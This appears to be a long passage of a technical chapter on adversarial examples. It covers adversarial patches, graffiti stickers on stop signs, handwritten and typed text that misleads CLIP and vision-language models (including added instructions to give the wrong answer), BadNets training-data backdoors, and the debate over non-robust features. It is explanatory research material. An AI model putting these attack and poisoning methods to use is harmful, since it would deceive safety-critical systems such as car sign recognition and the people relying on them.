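An attacker can put a cue into a scene to mislead a classifier, whereas nobody intended the metal token on an X-ray or the feeder beside a hummingbird to do so. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately changed so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the most studied kind, the attacker changes many pixels of a digital picture, each by too little for a person to notice. An *adversarial patch* is a visible pattern, confined to one region, that changes the classifier's output when somebody places it in the scene.

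Invisible changes and patches have different *threat models*, the sets of changes to an input that we assume the attacker can make. An attacker making invisible changes may alter every pixel, but only by a small amount, while an attacker using a patch may alter pixels by any amount, but only in one region. The attacker usually has to calculate invisible changes for one particular picture or object. A good patch still works after printing and in many scenes, so the attacker can make it without knowing what else the camera will record.

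### How a search produces a patch

The standard method comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. The attacker first chooses a target class $\hat{y}$, such as "toaster", and then looks for the patch $p$ with the highest score $S(p)$, where

$$S(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(x,p,t,l))\big]$$

Here $p$ stands for the pixels of the patch and $x$ for an ordinary picture. The transformation $t$ resizes or rotates the patch, and $l$ is a position in the picture. The computer draws $x$, $t$ and $l$ at random. The operator $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it into the picture at that position, covering whatever was there. $P(\hat{y}\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "toaster" for the resulting picture, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these random choices.

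The quantity in brackets is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, with "toaster" in place of the correct label. Finding a patch is therefore much like training a classifier, except that the network's parameters stay fixed and the pixels of the patch change. The process also resembles the way Mordvintsev and colleagues produced their images of dumbbells with arms.

Averaging over random pictures makes the patch work across scenes, because a pattern that needed a particular background, angle or size would do well on only a few of them. The logarithm strengthens this effect. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.5 in every scene, while another gives it 0.99 in half the scenes and 0.01 in the rest. The average probability is 0.5 for both, but the average logarithm is about −0.69 for the consistent patch and −2.31 for the erratic one, so the consistent patch scores higher. A probability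 of 0.5 is usually enough to make "toaster" the top answer among 1,000 classes.

In the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16, a standard convolutional network, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, which the network labelled "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in view.

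"Adversarial Patch" tested patches designed to make image classifiers answer "toaster". Patches of different sizes were pasted at random positions into 400 random test pictures. Some had been optimised against a single ImageNet network and others against five together. A third kind, optimised against four networks and tested on the fifth, imitated an attack by someone without access to the target network. All of these patches did far better than a photograph of a real toaster, so they don't work merely by adding a second object that the network correctly recognises. They were less effective outside the laboratory's own networks, and a commercial phone app gave the wrong answer only when the patch filled much of the picture.

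Brown and colleagues believe that the attack works because a picture may contain several objects but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn which object is the most salient. This fits Volkov and colleagues' finding that many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes. Brown and colleagues' explanation shows why a toaster beside a banana could change the label, but not why an abstract pattern does so more reliably than a photograph of a toaster. If they are right, a patch should do less harm to an object detector, which labels each object separately. The detector should label the patch "toaster" and still find the banana.

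### Stickers on stop signs

A few months before the toaster patch, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) had begun testing stickers on road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, they looked for black and white stickers that would make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Their search worked on the same principle as the toaster patch, but it averaged over photographs of a sign from different distances and angles, and confined the changes to the sign's surface. They shaped the stickers like graffiti because drivers are used to seeing vandalised signs and usually ignore them.

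They tested the stickers on two small classifiers they had built, one trained on US signs and the other on German signs, with the German stop signs replaced by US ones. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier labeled as the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stickers, stationary camera | Stickers, camera in a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
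| US signs | 91% | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs | 95.7% | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary tests used only 15 combinations of distance and angle, so 80% means 12 of the 15. Some of the successes were narrow. For example, from five feet away at a 45-degree angle, the US classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. Still, the stickers worked from many positions and on video from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour, which was new at the time.

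The attack was easier because the researchers had full access to the classifiers' parameters and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With a more random crop, the classifiers produced the chosen speed limit in about 70% and 60% of pictures, though they still failed to output "Stop" in at least 90%.

A car has to find a sign in the whole scene before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection soon after the first results appeared, and Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method worked against a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system in a vehicle, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions.

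### Tests on commercial cars

One vulnerable vehicle doesn't show how common the problem is. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for a security conference in February 2025. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, giving five functions to attack. The researchers reproduced three published methods, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used each to design stickers on two public networks, without access to the cars' own software. The stickers were meant to hide a sign from the car, so that its display would not show the sign when the driver needed it.

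Of the 30 combinations of stickers and functions, two worked in all three attempts and the other 28 never worked. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function, so a third of the stickers worked on that function and none worked on the other four. The overall success rate of 6.67% is therefore not the chance that a sticker will work on a given car. The average was 51.6% in the original papers, where researchers had mostly tested one academic network with stickers designed on another.

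The researchers also found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. The three cars treated the sign as present until they had passed that spot.

A sign is harder to hide from a car that remembers earlier detections, because the sticker has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If the car has $n$ chances to detect the sign and the sticker works on each one independently with probability $s$, the chance of hiding the sign is $s^n$. With $s = 0.848$, the rate that Eykholt and colleagues measured from a moving car, and $n = 20$, that chance is less than 4%. A car that instead accepted the result from most of its frames would almost certainly miss the sign.

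A fake sign is more effective when the car remembers signs, because the car only has to detect it once. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one detection is $1-(1-s)^n$, which is 64% for 20 attempts at 5% each. Consecutive video frames are similar, so the attempts aren't independent and this calculation exaggerates the advantage. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks dropped from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full access to the network.

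Memory doesn't explain the results on the four cars, though. The car that missed its stop signs had memory, and the only car without it resisted every sticker. Differences between the public networks and the cars' own networks are at least as likely a reason. The researchers also tested the cars only on sunny afternoons, on the roof of a car park, at five miles per hour. They estimate that their results apply to a third of the US cars with such systems sold in 2023, but this counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. The safest conclusion is that stickers designed on public networks seldom work on commercial cars, but can work every time on a car that is vulnerable to them.

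### Everyday objects as patches

A patch can be a photograph of an everyday object rather than an abstract pattern. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) used a network's internal features to work out which objects would change its classification, then pasted photographs of those objects into pictures.

Their method maps what a network has learned. They passed a million ImageNet pictures through a network called InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activity at a random position in each picture. A program arranged these records so that similar ones lay close together, divided the arrangement into a grid, and averaged the records in each square. For each average, it generated an image that would produce that activity. The researchers could then compare the parts of the map that supported two similar classes and look for features that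 the network used to tell the classes apart.

One of the features that favored "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like a baseball. The network appeared to use the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. Pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the top answer to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball". In a companion post for Google, Carter (2019) called this a shortcut.

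The map led to other examples. A detector for steam locomotives also responded to divers' air tanks, so pasting in something round and metallic could change "snorkel" to "scuba diver". Noodles made the classifier more likely to choose "wok" over "frying pan". The researchers suspected that the training pictures showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans, but they didn't count the pictures to check.

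Carter and colleagues tested this by trying ten pasted images for each pair of classes on 1,000 pictures of the original class. The classifier's label changed to the target class for about two in five pictures, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each picture. They also pasted in random noise to check that the objects weren't merely covering up evidence for the correct class. They acknowledge that adversarial patches work much more reliably, but with their method a person can understand why the attack should work before trying it.

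Later researchers combined the two approaches. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, they used a computer search to find patterns that change the label, guessed from the results which objects a network associates with which classes, and tested each guess by pasting one natural photograph into another.

### Written words as patches

The simplest patch is a handwritten note. CLIP, the OpenAI network from the comparison of shape and texture, learned from pictures paired with captions instead of labels from a fixed list of classes. It turns a picture into one list of numbers and a piece of text into another, and training makes the two lists similar when the text is the picture's caption. To classify a picture, a user supplies possible labels and picks the one whose list is closest to the picture's.

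In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP that respond to the same idea in several forms. One responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP label it "piggy bank". In its account of the work, OpenAI called such manipulations *typographic attacks* and compared them with the adversarial patch, noting that they need only pen and paper.

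There is good evidence that CLIP-style networks learn to rely on text in pictures from their training data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web pictures that other groups have used to train their own versions of CLIP. More than half of the pictures contained text, such as the title on a book cover. About 15% of the words in the captions also appeared in the matching picture, or 30% if near matches count. A network can therefore lower its training loss by matching many pictures to their captions using only the words in the picture.

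When Lin and colleagues painted over the text in pictures, CLIP's average score for the match between picture and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas of similar size chosen without regard to the text lowered it only to 0.326. They also trained new networks on selected parts of LAION-2B. Those trained on pictures whose captions repeated the visible words became good at matching text but lost most of their ability to recognise objects.

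The filtering of LAION-2B may have unintentionally strengthened the correlation between the words that appear in an image and its caption. OpenAI's CLIP was used to discard image-caption pairs that matched poorly, which favoured pictures containing the words of their captions. Networks trained on a dataset filtered this way can then learn the same preference.

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The model had to choose between the object's name and the handwritten word, such as "clock" and "taxi". Guessing would give 50% accuracy. As a control, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note. The table gives some of their results.

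| Model | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14, trained by OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| Same design, trained on the CommonPool collection | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's CLIP relied on the word more often than on the object. Across 99 networks that compare pictures with text, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. The networks in the first two rows have the same design but different training data, which suggests that the data matter a great deal. Another comparison supports the suspicion about filtering. A smaller network scored 88.7% on the photographs with visible writing when trained on an unfiltered collection of web pictures, and 71.2% when researchers had first filtered the collection with CLIP.

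In the last four rows, a language model answers questions about the picture. Westerhoff and colleagues found that a larger language model usually helped, even when the vision network that processes the picture was vulnerable. LLaVA 7B and 34B both use an OpenAI vision network that scored only 33.9% by itself.

Stronger language models have not solved the problem. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) asked newer models whether pictures were real photographs or computer-generated. They added a short line of text to each picture that the model had classified correctly. The table shows how often the answer then became wrong.

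| Text added to the picture | GPT-5.4, real photo called fake | GPT-5.4, fake called real | Claude Sonnet 5, real photo called fake | Claude Sonnet 5, fake called real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | 6.7% | 3.9% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| The wrong answer | 32.9% | 45.2% | 61.0% | 37.2% |
| An instruction to give the wrong answer | 32.5% | 57.8% | 35.4% | 40.2% |
| A file path containing the wrong answer | 79.5% | 17.4% | 97.4% | 13.8% |

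The random words covered as much of the picture as the instruction but changed far fewer answers, so the meaning of the text mattered. An instruction to give the correct answer also fixed 74% of the mistakes made by Ivy, a model built to detect fakes, compared with 38% for random words.

These rates are much higher than GPT-4o's on the sticky notes, but the task is much harder. Without any added text, GPT-5.4 recognised only 49% of the fakes and Claude Sonnet 5 only 42%, whereas nearly every model could tell a clock from a taxi. A misleading cue has more influence when the picture provides little usable evidence.

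The type of text may matter too. In 42 of 48 comparisons, models were more vulnerable when they reasoned step by step before answering than when they answered directly, and their reasoning sometimes cited the added text as evidence. Among three sizes of Qwen3.5, the smallest was generally the least vulnerable, the reverse of the LLaVA result. One possible reason is that a file path containing the word "fake" could be real evidence about where a picture came from, whereas a note reading "taxi" is no evidence that the clock beside it is a taxi. A model that is better at finding and using such evidence would then be easier to mislead with false evidence.

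Some recent models are hard to mislead with words when the object is easy to see. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026), researchers added a spoken sentence naming the wrong object to the sound of a video. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B answered with the named object on 24.3% of questions about what was visible, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so on only 0.15%. Attackers can also choose and place words more carefully than in the sticky-note examples. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes a system in which a language model plans text that looks natural in the scene. The system also misled leading models in physical settings.

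### Stickers planted in the training data

An attacker who can influence training can build a weakness into the network instead of finding one afterwards. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays another company to train a network, or downloads an already trained one. A dishonest supplier can add pictures to the training set that contain a chosen mark, called a *trigger*, and give them the wrong label. The network then learns a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes its answer whenever the trigger is present.

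In their main experiment, researchers used a sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger. They pasted it onto stop signs in the training pictures and labelled those signs as speed limits. The trained networks labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. To check that this worked outside the data set, the researchers put an ordinary yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

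With the yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on signs without stickers, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a customer would have had little reason to suspect anything. The ordinary test doesn't detect the backdoor because none of its pictures contain the trigger. Worst-group accuracy would reveal it only if the tester knew to create a group of stop signs with yellow squares.

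Every stop sign with a yellow square in the training set is labelled "speed limit", so the rule with the lowest loss has to take the square into account. Even a perfect learner would therefore learn the backdoor. Gu and colleagues similarly describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models" but regard responding to a particular mark as something networks are supposed to be able to do. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a defence against adversarial examples.

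Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. The researchers took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last layers to recognise Swedish ones. The new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. When they started from a clean US network instead, the trigger changed accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

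### What each attack exploits

All of these attacks place something visible in the scene, but some use a correlation already in the training data, some use one the attacker planted there, and others use a pattern the attacker found by searching the trained network.

| Attack | What it exploits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written word beside an object | Correlation already in the data | Captions often repeat the words visible in web pictures, and training on such captions strengthens the effect |
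| Noodles in a frying pan | Probably a correlation already in the data | Carter and colleagues suspected this but did not count the pictures |
| Yellow square on a stop sign | Correlation planted in the data | Gu and colleagues added the mislabelled pictures themselves, and honestly trained networks react far less to the square |
| Toaster patch and graffiti-like stickers | Pattern found by searching the network | The search used only the network's outputs and parameters, and the toaster patch outperformed a photograph of a toaster |

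The baseball doesn't fit neatly into any of these. ImageNet seems unlikely to have many pictures of great white sharks with baseballs, so the network probably didn't learn to associate the two. A shark's teeth are a core feature, and the network's detector for them was too crude to distinguish them from red stitching. This suggests that the error came more from how the network extracted the feature than from the mix of training pictures.

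Patterns found by search are also hard to separate from existing correlations, because a search shows that a pattern works but not where the network got it. The pattern could be an exaggerated form of something that does predict the label in the training pictures. Pasting in natural photographs can test this when the pattern resembles a recognisable object, as with the noodles, but is less useful when the pattern is abstract.

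The toaster patch also worked on a network that wasn't used to create it, so it didn't depend on one network's particular parameters. But all five networks, including this one, were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so the test doesn't show whether the pattern they shared came from the images or the design.

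## Do adversarial examples use real patterns in the data or flaws in the network?

To find out whether patterns like the toaster patch come from the data or the network, researchers have mostly studied invisible changes to pictures. Such a change can make a network label a dog as a cat, and the same change often works on separately trained networks. It may exploit a flaw in the network, such as an arbitrary response to images unlike any in the training set, or it may add a faint pattern that occurs more often in pictures of cats.

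*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that real patterns in the data explain much of why adversarial examples exist. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but the loss doesn't favour ears and tails over an equally predictive pattern that people can't perceive.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *ρ-useful* if it correlates with the label:

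$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is *γ-robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ in the set $\Delta$ that the threat model allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful *non-robust feature* predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative. Formally, it meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more.

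An invented example shows how an invisible pattern can predict a label so well. Suppose each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). In cat pictures, each number is on average 0.01 above or below its usual value, following a fixed pattern, and dog pictures have the opposite pattern. Each number also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a single number is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But we can combine all 3,072 by taking each number's difference from its usual value, flipping the sign wherever the cat pattern is below the usual value, and averaging the results. This average is centered on 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only $0.2/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.0036$, so its sign gives the right label 99.7% of the time.

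An attacker who can change each number by 8/255, or about 0.031, can move a cat's average from 0.01 to about −0.021. On the scale used in the definitions, the correlation falls from 0.94 to about −2.0. The arithmetic is more complicated for real photographs because their pixels vary together, but many weak signals can still add up to a strong one, and an attacker can counteract all of them at once.

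Robust features can still be spurious. A pasture in the background is a robust feature because no invisible change to the image will make it look like sand, but the designers don't want the label to depend on it. By contrast, the fine texture of a cat's fur could be non-robust even though it belongs to the cat.

### Training on pictures rebuilt from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues first tested whether changing only the training pictures could make a network more robust. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels square. They started with a network that had gone through *adversarial training*, which uses deliberately altered pictures to teach a network to resist small changes. The features this network relied on should therefore be mostly robust.

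For each training picture $x$, they built a replacement $x_r$. They picked another training picture at random, regardless of its label, and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps to minimise

$$\lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

where $g$ gives the numbers that the robust network computes just before its final output. They gave the result the label of $x$. The replacement therefore has the features that the robust network would use to classify $x$, while its other features come from the random starting picture and should have no connection with the label.

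They then trained a new network on the replacement pictures using standard methods and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

| Training pictures | Training method | No attack | Weak attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
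| Rebuilt with a standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Even the stronger attack, spread evenly over a picture, changes each number by only just over 2 of the 255 brightness levels. The second row shows that standard training can produce a fairly robust network if the pictures are different, so the training method can't be the only cause of vulnerability. The control shows that rebuilding the pictures doesn't by itself explain the robustness. However, the robust network determined which features to keep, so the experiment still relied on adversarial training and transferred its benefit into the pictures.

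Training on rebuilt pictures also helps only against small changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found little robustness with a more reliable set of attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. With changes of up to 3 brightness levels, a network trained on rebuilt pictures got 42.2% right, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. With changes of up to 8 levels, the network trained on rebuilt pictures got 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

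### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network could learn anything from the changes in adversarial examples alone. They trained a standard network, chose a wrong class for each training picture, and computed a small change to the picture that made the network predict that class. They labeled the altered picture with the wrong class. Then they trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

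They chose the wrong classes in two ways. One version used a random class for each picture, and the other always used the next class on the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". They also ran both versions on a simplified ImageNet with nine groups of animals.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
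| Altered pictures, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result in the last row is surprising because, to a person, that training set has every dog labelled "frog", every cat labelled "deer" and so on. A network that learned from the visible animals would make the same swaps in the test and get almost everything wrong. The actual network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Only the invisible change connected the altered dogs with real frogs, so that change must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary pictures of frogs. If it had only exploited a quirk of the first network, learning it would not have helped with ordinary pictures.

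The version with random labels is weaker evidence, because small changes can carry traces of robust features too. Gabriel Goh showed this in one of six comments on the paper that the online journal Distill published in August 2019. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain how it happens in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but a small push towards the assigned class restores a little of it, and a network could learn from that. When every dog is labelled "frog", the robust features point firmly to the wrong answer and a small push can't reverse them, so this leakage can't account for the 43.7%.

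The result also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often works on others. Networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same non-robust features. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered pictures with next-class labels. The types that learned most from these pictures were also misled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

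### What kind of pattern is a non-robust feature?

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer commented that the finding was a special case of the well-known tendency of networks to rely on superficial correlations and fail when those correlations change. In their view, an adversarial example is the worst possible change. They pointed to networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only the finest detail in each picture, although the filtered pictures looked plain grey to people. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this evidence but replied that most researchers had treated such fragility as a defect that better models would eliminate.

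Non-robust features are partly like the pasture behind a cow, because training rewards the use of both for predicting the label. But the pasture can stop predicting the label when somebody photographs a cow on a beach, whereas a non-robust feature might keep working on ordinary photographs everywhere and fail only when an attacker reverses it. Whether it does depends on whether the feature is an artefact of how people collected the pictures or a small part of the object.

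Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found evidence that some non-robust features belong to the object. They trained networks on pictures altered and relabelled so that only non-robust features could help, then tested them on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature had nothing to do with each other, the networks should have done no better than guessing. With random wrong labels, they scored between 21% and 23% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. With a fixed swap of labels, which guards against leakage, they scored only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, but 22% to 24% on the nine groups of animals, where guessing gives 11%.

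Springer and colleagues conclude that networks respond to small patterns inside larger ones, such as the whiskers on a cat's face. Photographing cats in more places would remove a background cue but not the whiskers. However, the margin on CIFAR-10 is small, and we can't tell from the experiment what share of non-robust features are of this kind.

Li and colleagues are more sceptical that non-robust features count as features. They used methods that don't need labels to train networks on pictures rebuilt to contain only non-robust features, then added a simple classifier. One label-free method, contrastive learning, teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. On a small version of ImageNet, a network trained with labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with natural pictures, but one trained by contrastive learning kept only 7.4%. For pictures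 with robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%.

Li and colleagues argue from this result that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. But they extracted the features from a network trained with labels, so the pictures contained the features that kind of network uses. Networks trained by other methods may have their own non-robust features. The result does show that these features are much less generally useful than visible ones, but they could still predict labels.

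A useful feature only has to predict the label on average, so it can still mislead on particular pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained (robust) one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. The standard network alone was right on 10.0% of the pictures, and the robust network alone was right on 4.3%. Removing fine detail from this second group corrected the standard network's answer on up to 31.8% of them.

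Zhang and colleagues infer that non-robust patterns caused the standard network's errors on those pictures. That may be true for some, but any two networks will classify some borderline pictures differently, and almost any small change will correct some of the errors. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the pictures from the group and added about as many new ones, as we would expect if many of them were borderline. Comparing two standard networks that differ only in their random seed would help distinguish the two explanations.

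### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In another Distill comment, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern at all. The usual search changes a picture in whatever direction most raises the score of the wrong class. If that class is "plane", the search may make a dog slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted changes without any such help from the data, so he trained ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design from different random starts. He then searched for a change that minimised

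$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[L(f_i, x, y)]$$

The first term is low when the attacked network $f$ gives the wrong class, and the second is low when the other networks still give the right one. A change that adds a real feature of planes should affect all the networks, so the second term penalizes it.

Nakkiran tested these examples on a newly trained network and repeated the experiment with each image labeled as the next class, letting each pixel value change by up to 8 brightness levels.

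| | Usual search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target class | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New network gives the target class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the examples, ordinary pictures given their correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the examples, ordinary pictures given the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to call dogs "frogs", as a person would have from the same images. It learned almost nothing useful from the invisible changes to those images, so the changes must have exploited something peculiar to the attacked network.

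A second demonstration used pictures that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule based on brightness resists changes of almost half the range from black to white. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change about ninety times smaller reversed its answer on almost every test picture. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels. The vulnerability therefore came from wrong labels combined with a network flexible enough to fit them, not from any weak pattern that distinguished black from white.

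Nakkiran also objected that the formal definition of useful non-robust features is empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart. For example, a function could agree with "brightness" on every picture that can actually occur and have the opposite sign on all the others. It would predict the label equally well, but a tiny change that produces an impossible picture would reverse its sign. Every data set therefore has useful non-robust features under this definition, and whether they matter depends on which functions networks tend to learn.

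The definition allows such cases, and Engstrom and colleagues accept a similar point from Goh. They reply that their experiment shows more than the definition requires. If the first network had relied on artificial copies of robust features, altering a picture of a dog so that the network saw a "frog" would have left all the real evidence pointing to "dog". A new network trained on the altered pictures would then have failed on ordinary ones.

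They also said that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and a footnote in the original paper had already allowed for other causes. They argued that fixing flaws in networks will not be enough, because an attacker can still reverse patterns that really predict the label. Nakkiran's results don't contradict this. By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that some adversarial examples use real patterns in the data and others come from flaws in the network.

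### Measuring how many are bugs

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They call an adversarial example a *bug* if it doesn't work by adding or removing a feature of the data. Their test relies on the same idea as Nakkiran's search, that a real pattern should affect other networks too. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random seeds, and averaged their outputs to get $\tilde{f}$. They then computed

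$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde{f}(x_{\text{original}}),\ \tilde{f}(x_{\text{altered}})\big)}{\rho}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator $\rho$ is the typical distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes. Suppose an attack makes a network classify a dog as a cat. If the score is near 1, the other networks respond as if the dog had been replaced with a real cat. If the score is near 0, they barely respond to the change, so the attack probably exploits a bug in the attacked network.

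The table gives results for CIFAR-10. An example counts as a bug if its score is below 0.10. The table also includes networks trained with *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low under small changes to them.

| Largest change, in brightness levels | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: bugs among successful attacks | Sharpness-aware: accuracy under attack | Sharpness-aware: bugs among successful attacks |
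|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The share of successful attacks that are bugs falls from most to almost none as the attacker is allowed to change the image more. In an adversarially trained network, the share also falls, but at larger changes, from 36.6% at 8 levels to 3.5% at 32.

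These percentages cover only the adversarial examples that the usual search finds, and many more bugs may exist. With changes of 8 levels, Crawford and colleagues found almost no bugs in a standard network, but Nakkiran's search had produced examples that didn't transfer for nearly every picture with changes of the same size. The usual search seems to use real patterns instead of bugs once the allowed changes are large enough.

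The results for the sharpness-aware networks are a better reason to separate the two kinds. Sharpness-aware training reduced the share of bugs, but the average length of the change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. A training method can therefore remove many flaws peculiar to one network without making that network rely on patterns that are harder to alter.

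Four networks with the same design could share a flaw that has nothing to do with the data, and the score would count it as a feature. But Crawford and colleagues found that their non-transferring examples also behave differently in other ways. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, 85.7% of them returned to their correct label, while 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. Networks trained on relabelled non-transferring examples also did about as badly as guessing on ordinary pictures. These checks support the distinction for large groups of examples, but a high score for one picture doesn't prove that the pattern in it predicts anything.

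Crawford and colleagues also re-examined the network trained on pictures rebuilt from robust features, which loses nearly all its accuracy at 8 levels. Bugs accounted for less than a tenth of the successful attacks on it. The network had apparently gone back to using non-robust features, although the pictures were meant to exclude them. This fits Springer and colleagues' whiskers example, since a picture that contains a cat's face also contains its details. The result also suggests that the features a network uses depend on how it processes the pictures, not just on the pictures themselves.

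### How many images count as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in the set of all possible images that a network classifies as a cat with a probability above 0.9. They call this set a *perceptual manifold*. To sample from it, they start with random noise and adjust the pixels to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9.

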